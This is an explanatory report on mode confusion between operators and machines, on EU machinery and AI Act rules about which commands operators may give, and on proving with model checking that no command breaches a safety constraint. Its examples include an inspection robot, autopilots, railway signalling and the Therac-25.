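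In the mental model that Rushby wrote for the pilot, capture stays on from the moment the pilot arms it until the aircraft reaches the height. The two state machines agree if this statement is an invariant:

pilot believes capture is on ↔ (capture armed ∨ levelling off)

The program took 0.24 seconds to find the captain's sequence: arm capture, approach the height, change the rate of climb. Rushby then tried a repair that other researchers had suggested, which kept capture armed until the aircraft reached its height. The search found that the repaired autopilot disarmed capture if the pilot chose to hold the current altitude, which the mental model did not predict. After he undid that part of the repair, the search found that a second press of the capture button during levelling-off disarmed the setting but did not stop the manoeuvre. When he made the autopilot ignore the button during that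 phase, the search found no more disagreements with the mental model. The final model had only seven states, yet the researchers who proposed the first repair had examined their design by hand and not reported the problem with holding altitude.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any moment. He added a light showing whether capture was armed, had the pilot consult it before every action, and required agreement only after the pilot's own actions. The search found no disagreement. This is good evidence that the light works, but only for pilots who check it before every action.

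He says he aimed to find surprises rather than prove that none exist, and that he did not know whether his model matched the real MD-88.

#### What the operator needs to see

Degani and Heymann also combine a model of the machine with a model of the user's beliefs. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, they search the combined model for three kinds of state. In an error state, the two models disagree about the mode. In a blocking state, the machine can make a mode change that is missing from the user's model. In an augmenting state, the user's model includes a change that the machine does not make. The refused switch to MAINTENANCE leads to an augmenting state. According to Bolton and colleagues, Degani, Heymann and others applied the comparison to an autopilot, a cruise control and an automatic landing system.

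Heymann and Degani also used the method in reverse, to work out how little a display can show without causing confusion. The analyst groups the machine's states by what the operator must tell apart, and an algorithm merges states within each group as long as no inconsistency appears. The inspection robot's display has to show whether the gate is open as well as which of the four modes is active, because in MAINTENANCE the command to change to MANUAL works when the gate is shut and fails when it is open.

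An analyst can check a display without modelling anyone's beliefs. Bolton and colleagues describe an infusion pump with three messages that mean it is delivering medicine. Campos and Harrison tested whether one of these messages was on the top line of the screen exactly when the pump was delivering. The check failed because pressing a function key replaced the message while the medicine kept flowing. Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, searched the ISO standard for adaptive cruise control for every instance of four design flaws known to contribute to mode confusion. They then modelled eight driving scenarios to see which instances mattered in operation. These checks take less work than modelling an operator's beliefs, but they find only conditions in which someone might become confused.

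#### How closely the two must match

Most researchers require the machine and the mental model to be equivalent. Bredereke and Lankenau argue that this asks too much, because someone who knows that a phone will give either a ringing tone or an engaged tone isn't confused by getting one of them. They require only that the machine, as the operator perceives it, does nothing that the mental model excludes and refuses nothing that the mental model promises. If a trace is a sequence of events, and a failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may then refuse, the conditions are:

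traces(machine) ⊆ traces(mental model)

failures(machine) ⊆ failures(mental model)

Mode confusion occurs when either condition fails for behaviour that matters for safety. The first fails when the arm moves fast after a reset, and the second fails when the robot refuses to switch to MAINTENANCE although the operator thinks the change always works. An operator who knows that a reset may lead to either mode is not confused under this definition and can push the stick gently.

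Including perception in the definition also separates the causes of confusion. The operator may have learned the machine's behaviour wrongly, simplified it wrongly, missed a signal or lost track of the mode. Better training helps with the first two, but if operators miss a signal, designers have to improve it. Bredereke and Lankenau recommend announcing every choice the machine makes on its own, and checking that people can sense the announcement and take it in when they are busy.

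Bredereke and Lankenau applied the method to Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that steers round obstacles without a command from its user. A user who doesn't notice the detour keeps the joystick where it was, which would send the chair in the wrong direction after the obstacle. The software therefore returns the chair to its original heading unless the user moves the stick. Their analysis of the obstacle avoidance revealed several mode confusion problems, which they then resolved. Bredereke reports in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* that the two models took 1,200 lines of formal specification, and that the mental model came from a user interview while the machine's behaviour was reconstructed from its program code.

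An interview records only what one user believed at the time, and people forget and relearn. Bredereke and Lankenau acknowledge that their definition assumes a stable mental model. Bolton and colleagues describe how Javaux tried to account for forgetting by starting with complete knowledge of an autopilot and letting the rarely used parts fade. The faded knowledge led to mode confusion under rare conditions.

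### A pilot with requirements

To prove that a person and a machine succeed together, rather than search for ways they can fail through mode confusion, the analyst has to state what the person will do. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) does this for an air taxi with a human pilot and a software copilot. In one scenario, tall buildings make the satellite position unreliable, and the copilot notices that this position disagrees with two other sensors. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, and the copilot proposes another landing site. The pilot makes the final decision in both scenarios.

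Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave every component a contract, which states what the component guarantees as long as its inputs meet certain assumptions. The pilot got one too, although they put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks, since nobody can impose a specification on a person. One requirement is that the pilot answers an alert about a sensor, by agreeing or disagreeing, exactly one time step after the copilot raises it:

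pilot answers at step t ↔ copilot reported the sensor unreliable at step t − 1

From these contracts they proved nine properties of the team. For example, if the pilot disagrees that the sensor in use is unreliable, the copilot does not switch to another. Another property, that the pilot responds to alerts, is little more than a restatement of the assumption.

The exercise was still worth doing because it exposed nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, including one that let it recommend switching sensors without checking that the new one was reliable. Two came from translating the copilot into the model checker's language, and one was in the copilot's requirements. The last was in the pilot's requirements, where the modelled pilot chose a landing site one time step too late. An engineer can correct that requirement, but the correction won't make a real pilot choose faster.

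The proofs also don't fully connect, because the copilot recommends a particular sensor in the team model, but the actual software did not represent a recommended sensor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues could therefore match some requirements only in intent. They leave late or missing answers from the pilot to future work.

Designers can sometimes enforce an assumption about the pilot by restricting commands. The model assumes that the pilot commands an aborted landing only during the landing phase, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest greying out the button at all other times. The assumption then holds even if the pilot is confused, but no similar restriction can make a pilot respond to an alert.

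### A driver learned from a simulation

Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote their pilot model by hand. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) instead learned their operator model from data produced by a simulated driver built in ACT-R. The driver follows another car along a single lane.

The learning program feeds the simulated driver sequences of inputs, each giving the gap to the car in front as one of four levels. It records the resulting accelerations and builds a small state machine that produces the same ones. It then compares the machine with the simulated driver on random sequences, revises the machine wherever the accelerations differ, and tests it again. The final machine had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and gap level.

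Hajnorouzi and colleagues then used UPPAAL TIGA, a tool that solves timed games, to synthesise a strategy for the automation. The strategy moves between three levels of intervention:

| Level | When it applies | What the automation does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No hazard | Accepts the driver's acceleration |
| Advisory | The gap or the time to collision falls below a warning threshold | Prompts the driver to reconsider |
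| Intervention | Either falls below a critical threshold | Replaces the driver's acceleration with braking |

The tool found a strategy that keeps the following car behind the leader until it reaches its destination. The proved property sets no minimum gap, so a car one centimetre behind the leader would satisfy it. In a published extract from a simulation, the Nominal level does not behave as defined. The car's acceleration differs from the driver's choice at two steps, and at one of these the driver brakes while the car speeds up.

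The guarantee covers only the narrow group of drivers who behave like the learned machine. The machine is deterministic, so it has one response to any history of gaps, while real drivers vary. Random testing can also miss rare behaviour. Hajnorouzi and colleagues added the reaction times by hand and did not apply the step of their method that would refine the driver model after a failure. They say trials with real people are still needed.

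It would be useful to rerun the synthesis with a driver who may choose any acceleration at any moment. If the automation could still keep the cars apart, the safety guarantee would not depend on the learned model. The model would then matter only for the Advisory level, which helps only if drivers respond to the prompt.

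## What may an operator command when a machine is in a hazardous mode?

A safety guarantee that holds for every operator, including one who ignores prompts, must depend on which commands the machine accepts. The law already settles much of this for machines that people work near. The main European text is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. A correction moved the date from 14 January, according to *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by IBF Solutions, a company that sells machine-safety software.

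The regulation exempts some machinery made for nuclear installations, but suppose that it covers the inspection robot.

### Working with the guard open

Normally, an interlock must stop dangerous movement whenever the guard opens and prevent a start until the guard shuts. If a person could reach the moving parts before they stop, a lock must also keep the guard shut until the danger has passed. The robot's designer added such a lock to the gate after the model checker found the case of the technician with the forgotten torch.

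Maintenance staff sometimes need to see a machine move with the guard open, though. The regulation allows this if selecting the mode does four things at once:

| Requirement | In the robot's repair bay |
|---|---|
| Disable all other modes | Nobody can switch the robot to AUTO from the control room |
| Allow hazardous movement only through a control that needs sustained action | The arm stops when the person lets go |
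| Allow it only in reduced-risk conditions, with no hazards from linked sequences | The arm creeps, and opening the gripper does not set off the next movement |
| Prevent anyone from triggering it through the machine's sensors | A hand passing in front of the camera does not start a grasp |

If a design can't meet all four, selecting the mode must activate other protective measures that create a safe zone for the work.

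The mode selector must lock in each position, and each position must correspond to a single mode. A password or similar method can replace the selector if it restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. A physical selector would also remove the robot's mode confusion after a reset, because a reset into MANUAL while the selector is locked on MAINTENANCE would break the rule that each position corresponds to one mode.

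### Holding on and slowing down

A hold-to-run control moves the machine only while someone keeps pressing it. Holding an enabling switch permits movement but doesn't cause it. The usual enabling switch has three positions, and the machine can move only while the switch is in the middle one. The machine stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard, since a frightened person may do either.

The regulation doesn't define "reduced-risk conditions" numerically. For industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), better known as ISO 10218, limits reduced-speed operation to 250 mm/s, according to IBF Solutions. An arm at that speed travels 12.5 cm in the half second that a person might take to react, plus its braking distance, compared with a metre plus braking distance at 2 m/s. The limit gives a technician time to step back or release the switch, but it doesn't help someone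 whose hand is already between the arm and a drum.

The 250 mm/s limit does not apply to all manual work. ANSI, the American standards body, lists a manual high-speed mode in the standard alongside automatic and manual reduced-speed modes, each with its own requirements.

For the robot, the rules on open guards lead to this guard condition:

arm command accepted → bay empty ∨ (MAINTENANCE ∧ switch held ∧ arm speed ≤ 250 mm/s)

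The first term is "bay empty" rather than "gate shut" because a technician can go in and shut the gate behind them. The regulation requires either that the operator can make sure from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and people must have time to leave or prevent the start. A designer could therefore take "bay empty" to mean a sensor's output, the operator's check of a camera image or, if neither is possible, a siren and a delay, and these options give very different levels of protection.

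"Switch held" does not specify who holds the switch. If the operator in the control room holds it, a technician standing next to the arm can't stop the arm by letting go. The regulation also requires the operator to be able to control the parts they are working on from where they are working, and its definition of operators includes people who maintain and repair machines. On that reading, the original design does not meet the requirement, and the technician needs a portable control unit with both a joystick and an enabling switch.

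### One point of control

With a control unit in the bay and another in the control room, two people could command the arm at once. The regulation requires that using one control position rules out using the others, except for stop controls. ISO 10218 has a clause on the same subject, which IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, lists under the heading "Local control, remote control, and single point-of-control". As a guard condition:

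command accepted → sender has control ∨ command is stop

This resembles the handover protocol's single-controller property, except that anyone, such as a technician, can stop the robot without first gaining control of it.

The word "use" is ambiguous. Suppose the technician puts the unit on a bench to fetch a spanner. If use has ended, the operator in the control room can take over and move the arm while the technician is walking back. If it hasn't ended, a forgotten unit locks the operator out indefinitely. The safer interpretation is that control stays with the unit until someone deliberately releases it, perhaps with a key, and the operator accepts it. Someone will then occasionally have to walk to the bay to release a forgotten unit.

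Remote supervision of autonomous machines is more restricted still. The Machinery Regulation lets a remote supervisor only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices must be working. The control system must also perform its safety functions by itself "even when actions are ordered by using a remote supervisory function". Few legal texts come closer to requiring what engineers try to prove, that a command cannot bypass a safety constraint.

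It is less clear whether this protection extends to manual control. The regulation distinguishes a supervisor, who watches over an autonomous machine, from a driver, who may guide a machine by remote control. An operator who switches the robot from AUTO to MANUAL changes from supervisor to driver, but the sentence about performing safety functions regardless of orders mentions only the supervisor. A manufacturer might conclude that it may disable obstacle detection when a driver is in control, although the general duty to prevent foreseeable human errors from causing hazards would still count against that design.

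The regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment, and it bars operators from altering settings or rules where doing so could lead to a hazardous situation. The supervisor's key, which lets the arm within 10 cm of a drum, is therefore hard to justify as a way of relaxing a limit on the spot. It's easier to defend as a separate, slower mode that the manufacturer assessed in advance.

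### The emergency stop

The emergency stop must work at all times, whatever the mode, and it is the one command that the selected mode does not displace. Once someone has pressed it, the stop must persist until someone deliberately disengages the button. Disengaging it must not restart the machine but only permit a restart. The corresponding conditions for the robot are:

stop pressed → SAFE STOP

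reset accepted → button disengaged ∧ joystick in neutral

The first includes no further test, so a fault in a gate switch or a mode variable cannot block the stop. The second requires a neutral joystick, so a reset cannot immediately set the arm moving. A reset into MANUAL still requires the gate to be shut.

IBF Solutions lists the default reliability level, from a to e, that ISO 10218 requires for each safety function. The emergency stop needs level c, while the speed limit and the enabling function need the stricter level d. Level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level c means fewer than three. The emergency stop can be less reliable because the Machinery Regulation treats it as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them, since it depends on somebody noticing the danger and reaching the button.

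The regulation's wording is hard to apply when the robot is in the shield doorway, where braking would keep the door from closing. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger safeguard movements where necessary. Driving clear of the door before braking seems to be such a movement. However, the regulation excludes a machine's travelling function from its section on stopping. A different clause requires remote-controlled machines on the move to have devices that stop them "automatically and immediately" on a stop signal, or when no validation signal arrives within a set time. That clause doesn't mention safeguard movements.

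Read literally, the permission to move clear applies to the arm but not to the wheels, although only the wheels need it. The earlier lost-link rule, which has the backup controller drive the robot out of the doorway before braking, could breach the same clause. A manufacturer could argue that blocking a radiation door is itself the "potentially dangerous operation" that the clause is meant to prevent. It would be wiser to change the doorway, for example by adding a second door, so that a robot stopped in it no longer creates a hazard.

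A stop can also trap someone. If the arm has pinned a technician against the wall, SAFE STOP holds it there with the brakes on. The regulation requires the instructions to cover the devices needed for people's "immediate and gentle rescue", so the robot needs something like a hand-operated brake release that works without changing the mode.

### Permitted exceptions

In nuclear plants, automatic protection generally takes priority over manual commands. Other industries let a person suspend a safeguard for a while, under conditions.

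Chemical plants suspend safety functions mainly for testing and repair. Suppose a safety system shuts a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. To test the pressure sensor without shutting down the plant, a technician has to suspend that automatic response. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industry, allows the plant to keep running only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures make up for the missing protection. One such measure might be a second person watching a separate gauge, with a shutdown button within reach. The plant must also set a maximum time for the suspension and control it through a written procedure.

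The standard lets the plant choose how many hours a suspension may last and who signs for it. A typical procedure lets a shift supervisor approve a suspension until the end of the shift and requires a more senior manager to approve anything longer. A log records who suspended which safeguard, why, and when somebody restored it. A computer can check that a suspension is signed and hasn't expired, but it can't easily check that the second person is still watching the gauge, which the safety of the arrangement depends on.

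If a permit to suspend the robot's gate interlock expires while the gate is open, the robot can simply stop. A chemical plant, however, may shut down abruptly if a safeguard comes back on while its sensor is disassembled. An abrupt shutdown has its own dangers, so a warning before the permit expires is useful.

The European Train Control System, the signalling standard for cross-border rail in Europe, allows an exception through an onboard function called override. A train has permission to travel up to a certain point, and the system applies the emergency brake if the train passes it. When a fault prevents the signaller from extending the permission electronically, the signaller can authorise the driver to go on, and the driver then selects override. This suppresses the automatic braking at that point but leaves a speed limit in force.

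By default, the driver can select override only when the train is stationary. The train may then travel at no more than 30 km/h, and the suppression ends after 200 m or 60 seconds at the latest, though each country can set other values. The distance limit applies first unless the train averages less than 12 km/h. If the driver selects override so early that the suppression ends before the train reaches the point, the brakes still apply.

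The train checks its speed, the distance and the time, but it doesn't check that the signaller gave permission. The override therefore guarantees less than the supervisor's key, since a mistaken driver can select it without permission, but it limits how fast and how far the train can travel while the mistake goes unchecked. I think this is the better model for a robot, because a machine can measure metres and seconds far more reliably than it can judge whether someone was right to grant an exception.

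### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also regulates human control of AI systems that it classes as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 14*). People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no time limit for the halt.

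The phrase "in a safe state" fits the doorway better than the machinery rule for remote-controlled travel does, because a robot that blocks a radiation door has not reached a safe state. But Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, changed both its dates and its reach:

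| AI system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the AI Act lists itself, such as some biometric systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, where product law makes it high-risk | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Not directly; equivalent rules must apply under the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the date set for it comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

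Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises removing machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. It argues that until the new rules arrive, manufacturers have no equivalent legal duties on matters such as data quality and bias, and that voluntary standards cannot fill the gap. The criticism seems fair on those matters, but the gap is smaller for operator commands, because the Machinery Regulation is already more specific than Article 14 about who may move what, and when. The Regulation also requires that people can correct a self-learning machine at all times to keep it safe.

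Article 14 does not settle whether a system may refuse a person's command. It gives people power over the system's output to guard against dangers from the AI. An explanatory passage in the act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and for a system that responds to its human operator, but it leaves open whether the operator may override those constraints.

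The question is harder to answer if the safety filter is itself a high-risk AI system. Suppose an operator uses a joystick to command an arm to within 4 cm of a drum, and an AI component changes the command so that the arm stops at 10 cm. The changed command is the component's output, so the article, taken literally, entitles the overseer to override it and send the arm to 4 cm. The opposite reading relies on the article's stated aim of preventing or minimising risks to health and safety, and on the words "appropriate and proportionate". UN Regulation 157 avoids the problem for cars by expressly allowing the system to suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. Until the rules for machinery contain an equally plain provision, manufacturers would do well to keep the final safety limit out of the AI component.

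Only one part of Article 14 limits what people may do. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it. Legislators can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

### Why people defeat safeguards

All these rules depend on the safeguard being in place, and often it isn't. In 2006 the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published a survey on the bypassing of protective devices in metalworking. Respondents estimated that people bypassed about 37% of the devices, permanently or occasionally. The survey linked about a quarter of accidents at machines to such tampering. The data come from one industry in one country and are twenty years old, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But even if the true share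 of bypassed devices today were a third of the estimate, it would still be large compared with the failure rates that designers work to, such as the less than 1% chance that a safety function at level d fails dangerously in a year of continuous running.

People bypass guards mostly for practical reasons, such as to work faster, to see the workpiece better, or to avoid stopping the machine every time they clear a jam. They are most tempted during setup and fault-finding, when the designer may have provided no mode in which the job is possible. The Machinery Regulation requires that guards not be easy to bypass and that they allow essential work, if possible without being removed. The second requirement probably does more good, because a determined mechanic can defeat most switches.

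Suppose the robot's arm rattles only at full speed. In MAINTENANCE the arm can only move slowly, and in MANUAL the gate must be shut, so the technician can't hear where the noise comes from. The technician can get around this in seconds by taping down the gate switch, and could tape down a second switch just as easily. A microphone on the arm would remove the reason to do this, and a high-speed mode with an enabling switch and a marked place to stand might too.

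## How is it proved that no command can breach a safety constraint?

A designer can prove a good deal about commands as long as nobody has taped down the gate switch. The inspection robot is a simple enough example to show the whole argument.

The hazard is that the arm hits a technician in the repair bay. "Nobody gets hurt" is not a formula about the robot's variables, so the designer proves the constraint on the gate and the arm instead:

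G ¬(gate open ∧ arm fast)

Protecting a technician who shuts the gate behind them takes the "bay empty" condition as well, and a second proof of the same kind.

### A command that outlives its mode

The sixteen-state model had no route to a breach once the gate had a lock that releases only when the arm is slow and the mode is MAINTENANCE or SAFE STOP. But that model left out the queue, where the automation stores planned arm movements in AUTO until it can carry them out. Suppose the robot checks the mode only when a movement enters the queue.

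A yes/no variable for a queued fast move doubles the number of states to 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. Eight of them are forbidden, because the gate is open and the arm is fast. The model checker now finds a breach in five steps:

| Step | Mode | Gate | Fast move queued | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | AUTO | Shut | No | Slow |
| 1. The automation queues a fast swing, to begin when the camera is ready | AUTO | Shut | Yes | Slow |
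| 2. The operator takes control | MANUAL | Shut | Yes | Slow |
| 3. The operator selects MAINTENANCE | MAINTENANCE | Shut | Yes | Slow |
| 4. The technician opens the gate | MAINTENANCE | Open | Yes | Slow |
| 5. The camera becomes ready and the swing begins | MAINTENANCE | Open | No | Fast |

The operator and the technician both followed the rules, and the lock worked. The model doesn't include the camera. It allows a queued move to start at any moment, and the search covers every such moment.

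The repair has two parts. Every change of mode empties the queue, and the robot tests a guard condition at the moment a fast movement is about to start:

fast movement starts → gate shut ∧ (AUTO ∨ MANUAL)

In the repaired design the search reaches eleven of the 32 states, and none of the eleven is forbidden. For a model of this size, that settles the matter. For a larger one the designer can use induction, which means showing that the constraint holds at the start and that no single step can break it. The robot starts with the gate shut and the arm slow, so the constraint holds there. After that, only two kinds of step could break it:

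- Opening the gate. The lock releases only when the arm is slow, so the step ends with an open gate and a slow arm.
- Starting a fast movement. The guard condition allows this only when the gate is shut.

Every other step shuts the gate, slows the arm, or changes neither, so the constraint holds after any number of steps. The argument does not depend on who gave a command or why, so it covers any operator.

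The argument doesn't mention the queue either. Emptying it is still worthwhile, because an old swing could otherwise begin in MANUAL while the operator is doing something else. But suppose the designer had only emptied the queue and left out the test. The design would still be safe, but this induction would fail. Take the state in which the robot is in MAINTENANCE with the gate open, a fast move queued and the arm slow. It satisfies the constraint, and the next step breaches it. The robot can never get into that state, but the constraint alone does not rule it out, so the designer has to prove two further invariants that do:

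G (fast move queued → AUTO)

G (gate open → arm slow ∧ (MAINTENANCE ∨ SAFE STOP))

Finding such extra invariants is often the hard part of a proof by induction. A test just before movement avoids much of that work, and the proof still holds if someone later adds a second queue.

### Every route to the motors

The proof assumes that every fast movement passes the test. But the arm might also respond to the technician's portable control unit, a laptop plugged into the arm's own controller for fault-finding, or a routine that returns the arm to its home position at power-on. If the laptop's commands reach the motors without passing the test, the proof is still correct about the model but no longer shows that the technician is safe.

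The designer therefore has to list every connection to the motors. The test can then be placed after the point where they all join. Otherwise, each route needs its own proof. Good drawings help with the list. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a simulated chemical plant with eight control loops and eleven interlocks, whose diagram shows ordinary control signals separately from protective command paths. Software generates the diagram from the simulator's own definitions, and automated checks compare the interlocks' documented behaviour with the logic that runs. A real plant has no such definitions to generate a diagram from. Someone may have added a cable without drawing it, so listing the routes requires inspecting the hardware as well as the files.

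### Commands at awkward moments

The best public collection of faults of this kind is Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*. It describes 22 faults in industrial instrumentation and control systems, many of them from nuclear plants, and labels 14 as involving operator action. Engineers build the control logic by wiring together blocks such as AND gates, delays and memories. In each cycle, the controller reads its inputs and then calculates its outputs, so two inputs that change between readings appear to change at the same time.

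| Requirement | Blocks | Reachable states | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator can disconnect only one of three redundant subsystems at a time | 49 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | The operator turns one switch off and the next one on in the same cycle, twice |
| Disconnecting one channel blocks the others | 118 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | The operator turns several switches in the same cycle |
| Two control modes are never active together | 58 | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | The operator selects mode B, with A still selected, in the cycle in which a limit signal clears |
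| Alarm conditions raise an alarm | 65 | 4.9 × 10²¹ | The operator acknowledges the alarm before it occurs |
| The "close" command does not oscillate | 152 | 2.6 × 10⁶¹ | The operator keeps the command on after the limit has been reached |
| The "done" signal does not freeze | 34 | 2.2 × 10⁷ | The operator sends commands back and forth in quick succession |

In the first case, the logic never counts more than one active switch, yet all three subsystems end up disconnected. Someone turning knobs by hand would rarely make both changes in the same cycle, but a touchscreen that sent them in one message could do so every time.

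The inspection robot could have had this fault too, and the induction would have missed it because it considered only one step at a time. If the gate can open in the same cycle as a fast movement starts, the arm is still slow when the lock checks it and the gate is still shut when the guard condition checks it, so both steps go ahead. The robot avoids this because the lock requires MAINTENANCE or SAFE STOP, the movement requires AUTO or MANUAL, and the robot is in only one mode at a time. A reviewer might delete the mode from the guard condition as redundant, and the safety of the design would then depend on the empty queue after all.

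Both old and early commands are dangerous. In the alarm example, an operator who acknowledges too soon never gets the alarm, even after releasing the button. The system should accept an acknowledgement only if there is something to acknowledge, and should carry out a queued movement only while the mode that allowed it is still active.

Restarts break proofs in another way, by changing the state the system starts from. Pakonen's largest example, with 784 blocks, comes from railway signalling and concerns a set of points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. The controller locks the points at end B and then goes offline. While it is off, maintenance staff move the points to end A by hand. When the controller restarts, its memory still has the points at B, and it is receiving conflicting requests. After the conflict clears, the points stay locked although they should be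 free to move. Pakonen remarks that a person writing test cases would hardly think of this sequence of unlikely, unrelated events.

The induction for the robot began in AUTO with the gate shut, but after a power cut the robot can restart with the gate open and an old swing command still in memory. The proof must therefore start from every state in which the robot can power up. The simplest solution is to have the robot start in SAFE STOP with the arm braked and the queue empty, because the constraint then holds whether the gate is open or shut. *Formal Verification of Real-Time Function Blocks Using PVS* (2015) reports a similar problem from the nuclear industry. Attempts to prove two control subsystems correct with a theorem prover exposed a failure at initialisation in one and a missing assumption about the implementation in the other.

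Pakonen chose and simplified these examples, so they don't show how common such faults are. But they come from real projects, and the smallest would fit on one page of a drawing that several engineers had probably read.

### Ranking protection above the operator

Nuclear plants often have priority logic, which receives commands for a valve or pump from several sources and passes on the one with the highest rank. Suppose the protection system demands that a cooling valve open while the operator is commanding it to close. The requirement is:

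G (protection demands open → open command ∧ ¬close command)

This is easy to achieve and prove. The logic sends "close" only if the operator asks for it and the protection system is not demanding "open". But if the operator's "close" command is still active when the demand ends, the valve shuts at once, perhaps before the reactor has cooled. Designers therefore often make a protective action continue until somebody deliberately acknowledges it, which requires the logic to have memory.

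One of Pakonen's examples has a memory of this kind. A trip, here an automatic protective action, must occur when its criterion is met and continue until an operator acknowledges it:

G ((criterion ∧ H ¬acknowledged) → trip)

H ("historically") means "at every moment so far". The logic had 24 blocks and about 110 million reachable states. The model checker found that if the criterion was already met when the logic started, the memory's default setting blocked the trip, so an acknowledgement that nobody had given took priority over the automatic protection.

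Another example, with 29 blocks, concerns contradictory commands. The function must switch off when the ON command ends, but if ON and STOP are both active and end in the same cycle, it stays on. When ranking the commands, the designer therefore has to state which one wins while both are active and what happens when either or both end.

### The Therac-25

The best-known case of a machine acting on a command that its operator had replaced is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Some of them died. The machine could treat a patient with a weak electron beam, or fire a much stronger one at a metal target to produce X-rays. The safety constraint is short:

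G (strong beam on → target in place)

In two of the accidents, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software moved the target out of the way, as the correction required, but kept the beam at X-ray strength. In a later accident, the software skipped a position check because the counter that triggered the check returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator pressed a button at that moment. A hundred tests could easily miss this fault, but an exhaustive search would find it if the model included the counter.

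Bolton and colleagues describe a search that used generated operator mistakes and found problems in a radiotherapy machine, which shows that model checking can find faults of this sort. This is weaker evidence than the nuclear cases, because anyone who models such a machine today has read about the accidents and knows to include the correction and the delay.

### How many steps the search covers

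A model with 10⁶¹ states is far too large to search one state at a time. NuSMV, the model checker that Pakonen used, can represent sets of states as logical formulas and process each set at once. When that is too slow, engineers use bounded model checking, which examines every run up to a chosen number of steps, k. In the inspection robot's original design, it would find the queued swing with k = 5 but report no breach with k = 4.

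Bounded search is therefore good at finding faults, but finding none within k steps does not rule out a fault at step k + 1. This limit matters most for deadlines, because counting time takes many steps. *A Survey on Formal Verification Approaches for Dependable Systems* (2022) describes a study of fault tolerance in which Pakonen and Buzhinsky found that only bounded checking could handle the requirements that involved delays.

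Even a few seconds of driving can take many steps to check. Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020), in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, modelled the logic that decides which part of a car's control system is in charge after a fault. The car has a normal mode and three fallback channels. The driver may not be ready to take over, so they aimed to prove that the logic activates the prescribed mode in time after any one or two failures. The model had about 1,500 lines, 69 state variables and 38 properties, and they used bounded checking to avoid state explosion. Each step represents 10 ms, so covering the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 gives a driver after a takeover request would take 1,000 steps.

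Induction has no such limit, because it starts from any state that satisfies the invariant and checks only the next step. But it requires finding invariants strong enough to make the proof work.

### When the model is wrong

A model checker often works on a translation of the real program, and the translation may contain mistakes. *K-ESBMC* (2026) gives an example with a button, a timer and a light. The light comes on after someone has held the button for a set time and goes off when they let go, so it is never on unless the button is pressed. But a verifier called ESBMC reported a breach. In its counterexample, the timer had finished while the timer's input was off, which can never happen with the real timer.

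A false alarm like this wastes time, but an engineer can expose it by trying the counterexample on the machine. In *Formal verification of an industrial UML-like model using mCRL2 (extended version)* (2022), the analysts set the inputs listed in a counterexample and issued the same command, and the running system behaved exactly as predicted. A translation that leaves out something the machine can do is more dangerous, because it may produce a false proof, and a proof gives engineers no sequence of steps to try.

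A property can also hold trivially. If the designer forgets to let the technician open the gate in the model, the gate is never open while the arm is fast, and the model checker reports success. Similarly, a formula of the form "request → response" is true if the request never happens. The designer can catch this by checking that the relevant conditions can occur in the model, which for the robot means that some run reaches an open gate and some run reaches a fast arm.

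### Controllers built to be safe

In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) include this check in a method that constructs a safety controller instead of verifying a finished one. Their example is a work cell at a UK company, where a person, a robot arm and a spot welder handle the same workpieces. One hazard is the person standing close to the welding spot while the welder is active. The controller must then switch off the welder, stop the arm and tell the person to leave. Work may resume only after the person has left and a reset procedure has taken place.

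The model assumes a 5% chance that the range finder misses a person, a 10% chance that the operator enters knowing that the machines are running, and a 20% chance that a hazard the controller misses or handles too late leads to an accident. Gleirscher and Calinescu could not collect data from the factory and call these figures best guesses. The figures can't be close to the truth. If each applied once per work cycle, missed detections alone would cause an accident in 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1% of cycles, or one every five days at 200 cycles a day.

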